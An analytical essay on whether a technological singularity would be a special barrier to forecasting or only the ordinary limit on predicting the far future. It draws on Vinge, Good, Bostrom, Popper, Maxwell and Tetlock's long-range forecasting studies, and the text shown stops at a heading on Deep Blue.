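# Is the technological singularity a special barrier to prediction, or the ordinary limit on forecasting the far future?

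## What does it mean to say that the future cannot be predicted past a singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence, or human intelligence enhanced by technology, passes the human level and transforms the world very quickly. Vernor Vinge, the American mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the term, argued that once minds greater than ours exist, our models of the world will stop working and people could no longer predict the future.

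Critics reply that nobody could ever see very far ahead. On their general-limit view, prediction gets gradually harder with distance in time, each large invention makes it somewhat harder still, and superhuman minds would be one more such invention. On the opposing distinct-barrier view, the singularity blocks prediction in a way that other developments and mere distance in time do not. Which view is right depends a good deal on what "cannot predict" means, and Vinge himself used the idea in more than one sense.

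### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" in this sense goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science and game theory, by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam put no quotation marks around the sentence, so the word may be his own rather than von Neumann's. The remark is about the end of a way of life, not about prediction, and people might foresee such an end perfectly well.

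On the next page, though, Ulam wrote that von Neumann made political forecasts by extending his detailed knowledge of history forward through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where its values are already known, and a singularity is a point that no such extension can reach. Ulam drew no link between the two remarks. By his account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War proved right, but the new calamity he thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

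The second ingredient, superior minds, came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before the year 2000. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the idea further back, to a 1959 text by Good and to Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's leading AI systems. He declined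 to guess what later machines would be like, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

Vinge joined the two ideas and concluded that we could not foresee what lay past such a point. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a short 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, he wrote that history would reach a turning point, and that we could see into it no better than into the "knotted space-time" at the heart of a black hole. He also complained that a writer setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

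Vinge (1993) made the full argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected success within thirty years. A friend pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so he gave specific dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

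Vinge used an analogy to explain why he expected a break with the past. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge argued that machines able to run such experiments much faster still would open a period as different from human history as human history is from the life of animals. He could compare what might happen a month or a day after the event only to the rise of humankind.

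This argument combines two others, which Vinge's terms help to separate. By "weak superhumanity" he meant a mind of human quality that runs very fast. By "strong superhumanity" he meant a mind of a better kind, and he illustrated the difference by asking whether a thousand years of dog life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. A fast mind might be unpredictable because too much happens in too short a time, while a better mind might be unpredictable even to a forecaster with unlimited time, because the forecaster cannot work out what it would do. Vinge thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to the world after the singularity. He also said that superhumanity was the essence of the singularity for him, whereas von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, only very fast.

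The best-remembered phrase from Vinge's essay, an "opaque wall across the future", describes the experience of science-fiction writers. They had once set their most extravagant stories millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable in the near future. Their experience is some evidence of a limit on prediction, but a novelist has to supply characters, motives and the texture of daily life, and a forecaster can manage with far less. Vinge did not treat the wall as fully opaque either. In the same essay he writes a fair amount about life behind it, describing minds that communicate at variable bandwidths, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and still find uses for automation of roughly human ability.

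### How the claim softened

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify the idea by inviting 34 people to comment on it for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998). Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open debate followed from 6 to 20 September on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology. Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person, but these critics mostly challenged his conjecture that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

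He conceded some ground, replying that progress in a superhuman world would at the very least differ in kind from past progress and be less knowable. In the open debate he put this more briefly, saying that superhuman intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that his intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a tamer picture increasingly plausible. In that picture, the top level of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a person and draws on a vast internal organisation that works like extraordinarily good intuition. He added that he had never meant that anything would become infinite.

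Hanson found the new wording hard to object to. It replaces "unknowable", which is absolute, with "less understandable", which is a matter of degree. A supporter of the general-limit view can accept this, since farming and steam engines also led to worlds that earlier people would have struggled to understand. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "qualitatively".

In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) again made only a comparative claim, that what comes beyond the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". But in a later interview with the magazine Reason, he returned to stronger language, calling events after the singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Vinge (2010) then thought that we knew no more than in 1993 about the world after the singularity, because the intelligence of the leading players would be beyond us,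 but that "maybe" we knew more about the run-up. He kept his dates, and proposed the Cambrian explosion, the burst of complex new life forms about half a billion years ago, as perhaps a closer precedent than the rise of humans. When Vinge updated the 1993 essay for a reprint in 2013, he kept the image of the opaque wall.

People can quote Vinge from almost any decade in support of either the strong claim or the mild one. The two claims need to be assessed separately, because evidence that people could predict a few things about a superhuman world would refute the strong claim but not the mild one.

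### A singularity is not an event horizon

Vinge's 1993 essay does not contain the phrase "event horizon", although many people remember him for comparing the future to the event horizon of a black hole. The phrase comes from the writer and editor Stewart Brand, whose introduction to the version in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* (Vinge, 1993, *Technological Singularity*) mentions a metaphorical "event horizon" beyond which everything becomes unrecognizable. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to fix the association by naming Vinge's school of thought "Event Horizon" (Yudkowsky, 2007). Other accounts confuse the event horizon with the singularity. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* credits the 1993 essay with a comparison to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", but the essay mentions no black hole. Vinge made the black hole comparison in his 1983 *Omni*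 piece, where he correctly put the singularity at the centre.

In physics, an event horizon and a singularity are different things. An event horizon is a boundary around a black hole from which nothing inside can escape, not even light. A traveller could cross the horizon of a large black hole and notice nothing unusual, because the known laws hold on both sides of it. The singularity lies further in, where the theory fails. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, distinguished the two and quoted Stephen Hawking's remark that at the singularity the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future would break down". Physicists can even study singularities without event horizons, as Roger Penrose did in his 1965 theorem on collapsing stars.

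The mix-up matters here because an event horizon blocks signals but not calculation. A physicist outside a black hole can never receive a message from a traveller who has fallen in, but can still calculate what happens to that traveller, right up to the singularity. Taken literally, the event-horizon image would therefore allow a good deal of prediction about the other side. Vinge's own image, a place where the rules we rely on no longer apply, allows less. In the 2005 notes he gave it two sources: the mathematical sense of "singularity", in which some regularity breaks down without anything necessarily becoming infinite, and the physical sense, in which the rules profoundly change.

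### Three claims under one name

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen commentators of 1998, complained that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things. The programmer and essayist Tim Tyler later reproduced the list, in the course of arguing that everyone should drop the word altogether (Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, objected among other things that exponential curves have no singular points). The three are these:

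- Verticality: at some point technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: someone creates superhuman artificial intelligence. The word also names the thing itself, a mind that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field.
- Unpredictability: past a certain point we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Bostrom thought Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but found it unclear whether all three belonged to the definition of the singularity. If superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, but people had foreseen the outcome fairly well, we could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he thought it unfortunate that some people had built the third claim, unpredictability, into the definition.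 Doing so makes the claim true by stipulation and tends to stop people from thinking about it.

He also pointed out that the Unpredictability claim is a strong one. It means that nobody could know beforehand what the world will be like after the singularity, not only that we don't know now. Anyone who accepted that would have no reason to try to bring about a good singularity rather than a bad one, since no present action would have foreseeable consequences after it. Vinge did not accept this, and his advice presupposes some foresight. In 1993 he wrote that people had the freedom to set the initial conditions. In 2005 he urged them to try for a soft takeoff, a transition that takes years or longer, because he found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which by his definition might be over in less than 100 hours.

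Yudkowsky similarly sorted the field into schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claim of the Accelerating Change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technology helps create more technology. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so we can forecast the arrival of new technologies with fair precision. The core claim of Vinge's Event Horizon school is that minds better than ours would make the future weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that only someone at least as intelligent as such a mind could know what it would do, so the future is supposed to be absolutely unpredictable. The Intelligence Explosion school is Good's and Yudkowsky's own, and its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence sets off more than one further improvement of similar size.

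Yudkowsky noticed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a forecast for 2099. According to the strong Event Horizon claim, this must fail because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superior mind. According to the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, progress will be much faster than the forecast. Popular accounts often combine confident extrapolation with the claim that the future is unpredictable, even though the two are inconsistent.

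In the 1998 discussion, the writer Damien Broderick reported that the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg distinguished three versions of the singularity: a "Transcension", in which people become something more than human; an "Inflexion Point", at which progress is at its fastest and begins to slow; and a "Wall" or "Prediction Horizon", a date after which things become too weird to predict or understand. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous version, since many discussions of it end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about that world, much as a believer might end one with the will of God. His later survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings. It credits the prediction horizon to Vinge and gives two possible causes for it, rapid change or the emergence of superhuman intelligence. Vinge's distinction between weak and strong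 superhumanity already suggests an argument from each cause, and either argument could succeed even if the other fails.

### What counts as a prediction

People who say that something cannot be predicted often have one kind of prediction in mind, usually a date or a detailed picture. There are other kinds, and participants in this debate have made all of them.

| Kind | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
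| Date | A happens between two given years | Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence arrives between 2005 and 2030 |
| Probability | A has a certain chance, or is likelier than B | Vinge, 1998: a very hard takeoff is likelier than no singularity at all |
| Conditional forecast | If A happens, then B, with no date for A | Vinge, 1993: if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believe, the singularity may never come |
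| Exclusion | B does not happen, whatever else does | Michael Nielsen, 1998: even a dominant AI is very unlikely to send signals faster than light |

The Unpredictability claim applies only to what happens after the singularity, so it does not conflict with Vinge's dates for the singularity's arrival. A person can consistently predict when the singularity will come and deny knowing anything about what follows.

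Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, suggested a standard that applies to every row of the table. He took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and called an outcome predictable to the extent that we need not give all possible futures equal probability. Certainty would be too strict a requirement, since little besides the next sunrise would meet it. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would defeat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability that he would.

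This standard makes predictability measurable. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely outcomes leave one bit of uncertainty. If evidence shifts the chances to 90 and 10 percent, about 0.47 bits remain, so the evidence has removed slightly more than half the uncertainty. The forecasting horizon of a quantity is how far ahead a forecast of it is still better than assigning equal probabilities to the outcomes. Those probabilities depend on how the possible futures are divided. If the question is whether humanity survives, each answer gets one half. If survival is split into nine different ways of surviving, extinction gets one tenth. A forecasting horizon therefore applies to a particular question with a particular list of answers, not to the future as a whole.

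By this measure, the Unpredictability claim is extreme, because it implies that we would have no grounds for preferring one answer to another on any question about the world after the singularity that physics leaves open. Vinge's milder claim of 1998 requires only that our probabilities be spread more evenly across the possible answers than they were for earlier upheavals. Nielsen expected predictions about a world of dominant AI to be much less reliable than present ones, so he hardly disagrees with this milder claim.

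Prediction also differs from understanding, though Vinge did not keep the two separate. In Bostrom's example, we might know that the beings in charge of the future want as much pleasure in the universe as possible, and predict a good deal of what they do from this, without grasping what the resulting experiences feel like. Doctors reliably predicted that ether would put patients to sleep long before anyone could explain why, while meteorologists understand the atmosphere rather well but cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next spring. Our inability to imagine the life of a superhuman mind is therefore, on its own, weak evidence about how much of it we could predict.

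### Three tests of a distinct barrier

In the 1998 debate, Hanson argued that the essential difference between Vinge's claim and common views of the far future was timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would grant that our descendants a billion years from now might be very hard for us to envision, and that we can hardly set limits to what they will have achieved. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected superhuman AI within a few decades, and a world just as hard to imagine within a few years after that.

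This makes the general-limit view stronger than it may first seem. The world of a billion years from now is presumably hard to predict because so much will change before then, and the number of years matters only because change usually takes time. If a singularity packed that much change into a few years, we could predict far fewer years ahead, but a supporter of the general-limit view could accept all of this as the ordinary limit arriving sooner. Three tests show what more a supporter of the distinct-barrier view has to establish.

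Forecasting might fail at the singularity itself, or it might only get gradually worse with distance into the future. If the singularity is a distinct barrier, forecasts about the world after it should be much less accurate than forecasts that look equally far ahead to a world still before it, and the gap should be larger than the extra change would explain. This is hard to test because nobody knows when a singularity would happen. Suppose a forecaster answers yes-or-no questions about 2040 with 80 percent accuracy if no singularity has happened by then, and 50 percent, no better than chance, if one has. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected accuracy is 65 percent. As the chance that a singularity has happened rises from year to year, expected accuracy falls smoothly, even though it drops abruptly in each possible history. A gradual decline in overall accuracy is therefore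 compatible with a distinct barrier, so the forecasts to examine are conditional ones, such as forecasts of what follows if superintelligence exists by a given year.

Forecasters can normally reduce their ignorance with better information or better methods. Vinge's word "intrinsically" implies a limit that they cannot push back this way, and so does Bostrom's reading of the Unpredictability claim, on which nobody could have the knowledge at all. In 2010 Vinge reported no progress in seventeen years on understanding the world after the singularity, but this is only weak evidence of such a limit. Hanson had complained in 1998 that the word "unknowable" kept a great many capable people from thinking past a certain point, and a lack of results means little if few people have looked for them.

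The remaining test is whether the barrier covers nearly all questions or only some. Tyler observed that some things are unpredictable over a few seconds and others highly predictable over billions of years, and concluded that prediction does not break down at any particular point in the future. That is a fair description of the world so far. For the Unpredictability claim to hold, the singularity would have to end prediction at the same moment in nearly every field, including economics, politics and technology, with physics the only exception. A real barrier could also be narrower. For example, it might prevent us from predicting what superintelligent minds invent, but leave energy use or competition between them about as predictable as they are now.

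## Does every new development obscure the future to the same degree?

In a 1998 reply to Vinge, Hanson wrote that our vision of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp horizon that hides everything beyond it. He expected new kinds of minds within a century, including people who had copied themselves into computers, sped themselves up and begun to redesign their own thinking. He granted that these changes might make the future somewhat harder to predict, but denied that they would make prediction impossible.

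If the singularity is only an example of the ordinary limit on forecasting, forecasts should get worse gradually as they look further ahead, coarse forecasts should stay reliable for longer than detailed ones, and some questions should become unpredictable sooner than others. A special barrier would block coarse and detailed forecasts alike. The record of past forecasts fits the ordinary limit fairly well, but gives much less support to the idea that every development obscures the future equally.

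### Chaos, and who is looking

Tyler argued in *The Singularity is Nonsense* that the limit on prediction comes from chaos, the growth of small uncertainties about the present into large uncertainties about the outcome. In a chaotic system the error in a forecast multiplies by roughly the same factor in each stretch of time. Suppose that the error doubles every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. Ten doublings are enough for that, so the forecast lasts about 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would buy ten more doublings, which is only another 20 days. In general, if *d* is the doubling time, *e* the error at the start and *E* the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecasting horizon is

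*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*).

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even large improvements in data add little. The time an error takes to double matters much more, and it ranges from days for the weather to millions of years for the orbits of the planets. This is why astronomers can give the date of an eclipse centuries ahead but can't say whether clouds will cover it.

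Tyler rightly added that prediction has always had such limits and no doubt always will, but the limits can change. If decisions, trades and inventions followed one another a hundred times faster, the doubling time of forecast errors for anything that depends on them could shrink by a similar factor, and the forecasting horizon would shrink with it. Chaos explains why all forecasters have a short horizon, but it doesn't show that a singularity would leave that horizon unchanged.

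Alexander Chislenko, an AI researcher and another of the 1998 commentators, thought people were wrong to look for a single point. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon's position depends on the observer and shifts as the observer moves. For most people, he wrote, the singularity had already arrived. Nobody had a good model of the interplay of ideas and technology on which civilization's development depended, and most people had never tried to understand it. A future with more and smarter machines would look about as confusing to them as the present did. Meanwhile, he thought, large research groups might build increasingly accurate models of the whole system.

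Chislenko was right that ignorance of one's own world is nothing new. Few people could explain how a central bank or a vaccine works, but they can ask someone who knows or use someone else's forecast. Vinge's claim is about the best-informed people, who would have no better-informed human to ask after a singularity. Most people have long been unable to foresee new developments themselves, but this does not show that the best forecasters are unable to.

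### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Chaos theory usually takes the list of possible outcomes as given. A meteorologist who can't say whether it will rain still knows what rain is. New inventions add to the list, and the philosopher of science Karl Popper built an argument on this in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant theories that claim to find laws of historical development and to foretell the coming stages of history from them. Marxism is the standard example. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out the five steps from Popper's preface:

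1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is mistaken.

The argument depends mainly on its second step, which Popper defended briefly by saying that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". As naimisha_forest explains, if somebody in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper found his short defence convincing but did not count it as a proof. In separate work published in 1982, he argued that no scientific predictor,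 human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a predictor that worked out today what it would discover next year would have made the discovery today.

If the argument succeeds, it applies to every age in which knowledge grows, and the singularity is not a special case. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. Popper defined future knowledge as what people will know later and do not know now. By that definition we have none of it now, but this doesn't show that there will be any, or how much. The article compares him to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question whose answer they don't know. His reason is true, but the students may still know every answer on the exam.

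The writer expects unforeseen discoveries to shape the future, as they shaped the past, but this is a conjecture from experience. The limit it implies can therefore vary with how much unforeseen knowledge a period produces, whereas a limit that followed from logic would be the same in every period.

Mises Wire mentions but sets aside another objection, at least as important, that people can predict an invention without knowing how to make it. Some people predicted television this way around 1900, and Good did the same in 1965 when he forecast an ultraintelligent machine. Much useful forecasting is similar. A hospital that begins a drug trial knows roughly when it will learn the result and what the possible results are, so it can plan for each of them. The effects of an invention also usually matter more to the course of history than its workings. Television changed politics because millions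 of people watched it, and how the tube scanned the picture made little difference.

So Popper's argument rules out forecasting the content of a discovery in full detail, but not forecasting that people will make the discovery or, in outline, what they will do with it. Even this weaker result limits what else we can forecast. In 1890 a forecaster could safely have said that physicists would make important discoveries in the next fifty years, but without knowing that nuclear fission would be among them, the forecaster could not have foreseen the politics of 1950.

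Popper also limited his own conclusion. He accepted predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, which this report calls conditional forecasts. In a passage that naimisha_forest quotes, he said he had refuted historical prediction only so far as new knowledge can affect the events in question. Unpredictability is therefore a matter of degree. New knowledge affects the next year's work in a chip factory far more than it did in a medieval village. If machines began to produce knowledge much faster than people do, more of what happens would depend on things nobody knows yet. Popper's argument gives superintelligence no special status, but it allows some periods to be harder to predict than others.

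Some writers have used Popper's arguments against the idea of the singularity itself. In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone objects to futurists who treat exponential curves as laws of history and call the resulting predictions scientific. He says he is criticizing only this claim to scientific status, not the predictions themselves. His objection fits Kurzweil, who relies on such curves, much better than it fits Vinge's claim about what follows the singularity. Vinge and Popper agree that people cannot foresee the later course of history, but for Popper this had been true for as long as knowledge had been growing.

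### Maxwell's singular points

In his 1873 *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*, more than a century before Vinge, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described prediction failing at particular places. He called a system stable if an infinitely small change in its present state makes only an infinitely small difference later, and unstable if such a change can make a finite difference in a finite time. We can't predict an unstable system because we know the present only approximately. Maxwell called the places where prediction fails in this way "singular points." His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, the spark that sets a forest on fire, and a watershed where an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys we descend into.

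These points, he thought, are isolated and make up a negligible part of ordinary life. Between them, we can predict crowds by statistics, and people of settled character when they act in character. This picture differs from Hanson's fog because foresight is good over long stretches and fails at a few points.

Maxwell also thought that higher beings, such as humans, have more singular points than simpler organisms do. If the pattern continued, superhuman minds would have even more, and a world they ran would be harder to predict. That would support the distinct-barrier view, but Maxwell offered no evidence that the pattern extends beyond humans. One could also argue the opposite from his essay, because a mind that steadily pursued fixed goals would resemble his person of settled character, whom others can predict.

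Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* cites Maxwell to support the view that the outcomes of a singularity are practically impossible to foresee. The comparison only partly fits, because someone on Maxwell's watershed knows both valleys and is unsure only which one comes next. One bit of information would settle the matter. Vinge thought that we would not know what the possible outcomes were. Transpolitica's other example, a nuclear bomb whose trigger depends on radioactive decay, has the same problem, because although nobody can predict when it will go off, the result will clearly be terrible.

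Maxwell's idea fits the start of a singularity better than its aftermath. In his 2005 notes, Vinge suggested that a hard takeoff might begin as a side effect of "some random, innocent experiment", and that its warning signs might resemble those of an avalanche or an earthquake. If so, the date could depend on something too small for anyone to notice, even if forecasters had a fair idea of what would follow.

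### How fast forecasts get worse in ordinary times

These arguments don't establish how quickly forecasts become less accurate as they look further ahead. To measure that, we need old forecasts that someone else has since checked, and there are surprisingly few good ones. Luke Muehlhauser looked for them for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and reported in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that it was difficult to learn much of value from past exercises. Forecasters had usually given no probabilities, so nobody could distinguish confident errors from hesitant ones. Their forecasts could rarely be compared with those of a simple method, which made it impossible to tell whether the questions had been easy. Many forecasts were also too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it's unclear whether a machine that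 played excellent chess but could do nothing else would count.

Other forecasts on his list were precise. In 1972 someone predicted that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and it reached about 370. In 1980 someone predicted a world population of 6.35 billion for the same year, and it was about 6.1 billion. Muehlhauser chose these forecasts as examples of clear wording, so they can't show how accurate the average forecast was. They are also less impressive than they look, because it is easier to predict the level of something that changes slowly than how much it will change. Most of the carbon dioxide in the air in 2000 was already there in 1972. The concentration rose by about 42 parts per million over those 28 years, and the forecaster had expected about 53.

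Studies that check past technology forecasts against what happened are the most relevant to the singularity, but they are among the least informative. Muehlhauser found a few systematic ones, all with many of the faults above. He then commissioned a new study from researchers whose earlier large study had unusually transparent methods. The new study treated every statement as a forecast that some event would first happen around a certain year, which led to some odd verdicts, and he advised against drawing major conclusions from it. This evidence is too weak to show that technology forecasts are generally good or generally hopeless.

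Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied political forecasting since the 1980s, has produced better data. Most forecasts in his Good Judgment Project looked only one to six months ahead. According to Muehlhauser's summary, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance roughly 375 days before a question closed. "Superforecasters", the participants with the best records, did substantially better than chance that far ahead, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. How far ahead the questions could be predicted therefore depended on who was forecasting.

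The longest well-documented test came later. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, all of which could be scored by 2022. The forecasters judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and carry out a test explosion. Those in 1997 also judged which countries would lose territory to secession or see their borders change. The researchers chose things that change slowly, but not so slowly that the answers were obvious.

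In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) measured how well the forecasters had distinguished changes that happened from those that did not. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the change occurred had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

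| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, by specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| New nuclear powers, by generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes and secessions, by both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

All the scores are well above guessing, even at 25 years. This is a striking result from Tetlock, who co-wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics ten years out, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky guesses. The specialists also did better at 25 years than the generalists did at 5, so expertise mattered more than the length of the forecast. This supports Chislenko's idea that each observer has their own horizon.

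But the evidence is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period, so these three cases determine much of the result. Only four of the forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as specialists on nuclear weapons. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, answered on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and chose zero 65 percent of the time. Tetlock and colleagues attributed whatever long-range predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

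Some questions stay predictable much longer than others, and distance in time alone doesn't explain why. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Long Term Forecasting*, a commentary on another forecasting tournament, argues that a longer range multiplies the conditions a forecast depends on, until controlling for them all seems futile. This is a problem for a forecast that requires a particular chain of events. If ten events must all happen and each independently has a 90 percent chance, the chance that all ten happen is only 35 percent. The number of conditions matters much less when steady causes push towards the same result whatever happens along the way.

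Tetlock and colleagues report that the political scientist Daniel Treisman made a similar point about the nuclear results. A country needs certain technical means and a motive to build nuclear weapons, so a specialist can check for both, while borders change for reasons that differ from case to case. In Treisman's own research, the effect of economic development on democracy was easier to predict over the long range than the short range. Forecasts need not become less accurate as they reach further ahead if the causes are regular and take time to work.

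Another part of the 1997 exercise shows why the general-limit view should not rely too heavily on this record. Forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat in the next ten years. Specialists put it at 5 percent on average, and the others at 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if there had been a nuclear war before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, because they had been more dismissive of the risk. They concluded that the best forecasters will lose their lead after a sudden event whenever informed opinion took the danger less seriously than everyone else did. We can use records from a period without a great break to measure how foresight fades in such a period, but not to judge whether it would survive a great break.

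### Printing, farming and fire

In his 2005 notes, Vinge compared the singularity with the printing press, agriculture, fire, the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom and the beginning of life. As in 1993, he thought the rise of humankind was perhaps the closest analogy. The choice of analogy would hardly matter if every development obscured the future to the same degree. One way to test whether they do is to imagine what a well-informed observer shortly before each event could have said about the world after it.

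An observer in 1450 who saw Gutenberg's press could have predicted cheaper books and more readers, but the Reformation and the scientific journal would have been much harder to foresee. Printing made some questions about the future harder to answer, but most of the questions people asked had little to do with it. Harvests still depended on the weather, kings still fought over inheritances, and a forecast of either for 1500 was about as good as it would have been without the press.

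Agriculture changed far more. A forager twelve thousand years ago could not have foreseen cities, taxes or writing. But several thousand years passed between the first farms and the first cities, and anyone living then could predict their grandchildren's lives quite well from their own. Fire changed human life at least as deeply, and even more slowly. The rise of humankind changed more than either. A visiting biologist who had studied Africa's large mammals three hundred thousand years ago could have estimated the future numbers of most of them from the food and space available. The same method would not have predicted that humans, then a fairly rare ape, would reach a population of eight billion, or what their effects on the other species would be.

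New developments obscure the future to very unequal degrees, and some make it easier to predict. Printers spread astronomical tables and almanacs, and farmers built grain stores that made the next winter's food supply more predictable. A technology's effect also depends on what we are trying to predict. Computers have made it harder to predict what an office will look like in twenty years, but much easier to predict the weather a few days ahead.

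Supporters of the general-limit view can give up the claim that every development obscures the future equally and still keep most of their position. They can argue, more carefully, that a development obscures the future in proportion to how much it changes the world. Superintelligence could then obscure the future more than anything since the rise of humankind, because it would change more, but it would differ from printing only in degree.

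### Equally per year, or equally per development?

The word "equally" is also ambiguous. It could mean that each calendar year ahead makes the future harder to predict by the same amount, whatever happens in that year, or that each development does, however long it takes to arrive. The two readings are equivalent only if developments come at a steady pace.

The per-year reading fits the evidence poorly even in ordinary times. Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average error grew 2.5 times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons, although the forecasts covered largely the same years. More also happened to borders, with 9 of the 40 border questions ending in a change over 25 years, compared with 5 of the 42 nuclear questions.

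In the same data, error grows as events accumulate. Only one of the nuclear forecasts had come true after five years. Someone who knew how often countries went nuclear, but not which ones would, would have had an average error of about 0.02 at five years and about 0.10 at 25, because more countries had changed by then. The actual forecasters' error grew roughly half as fast. The sample is small, and borders may also be harder to predict for the reasons Treisman gave. Still, the results fit the per-development reading much better than the per-year one.

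On the per-development reading, faster progress shortens foresight measured in years. If each development has a 1 percent chance of overturning a certain forecast, the forecast has about an even chance of surviving 69 developments. Those 69 developments take 69 years at one a year, about seven years at ten a year, and about sixteen months at one a week. At the faster rates the forecaster can see far fewer years ahead, despite being no worse at allowing for any single development.

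Developments are hard to count, however, and they differ in size. The computer could count as one development or as ten thousand, and the rise of humankind is plainly not the same size as the printing press. If we measure a development's size by how badly it upsets forecasts, the claim that developments obscure the future in proportion to their size becomes true by definition. Bostrom saw a similar mistake in building unpredictability into the meaning of "singularity". To be informative, the claim needs an independent measure of size, such as the change in economic output or energy use.

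By such a measure, supporters of the general-limit view should expect a superintelligence that doubled the world's output to upset forecasts about as much as earlier doublings did. Supporters of the distinct-barrier view should expect it to upset them considerably more, because it could take over the important decisions on Earth. No new kind of mind has done that since humans did. Printing, farming and fire changed what people could do, but people still made the decisions, so forecasters could draw on what they knew about people.

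## Must a forecaster be as intelligent as the mind being forecast?

If superintelligent machines took over the important decisions, forecasters would have to predict minds better than their own. Vinge's stronger claim is that nobody can predict decisions that good, even if the machine spends a year on each one.

### The argument from Deep Blue

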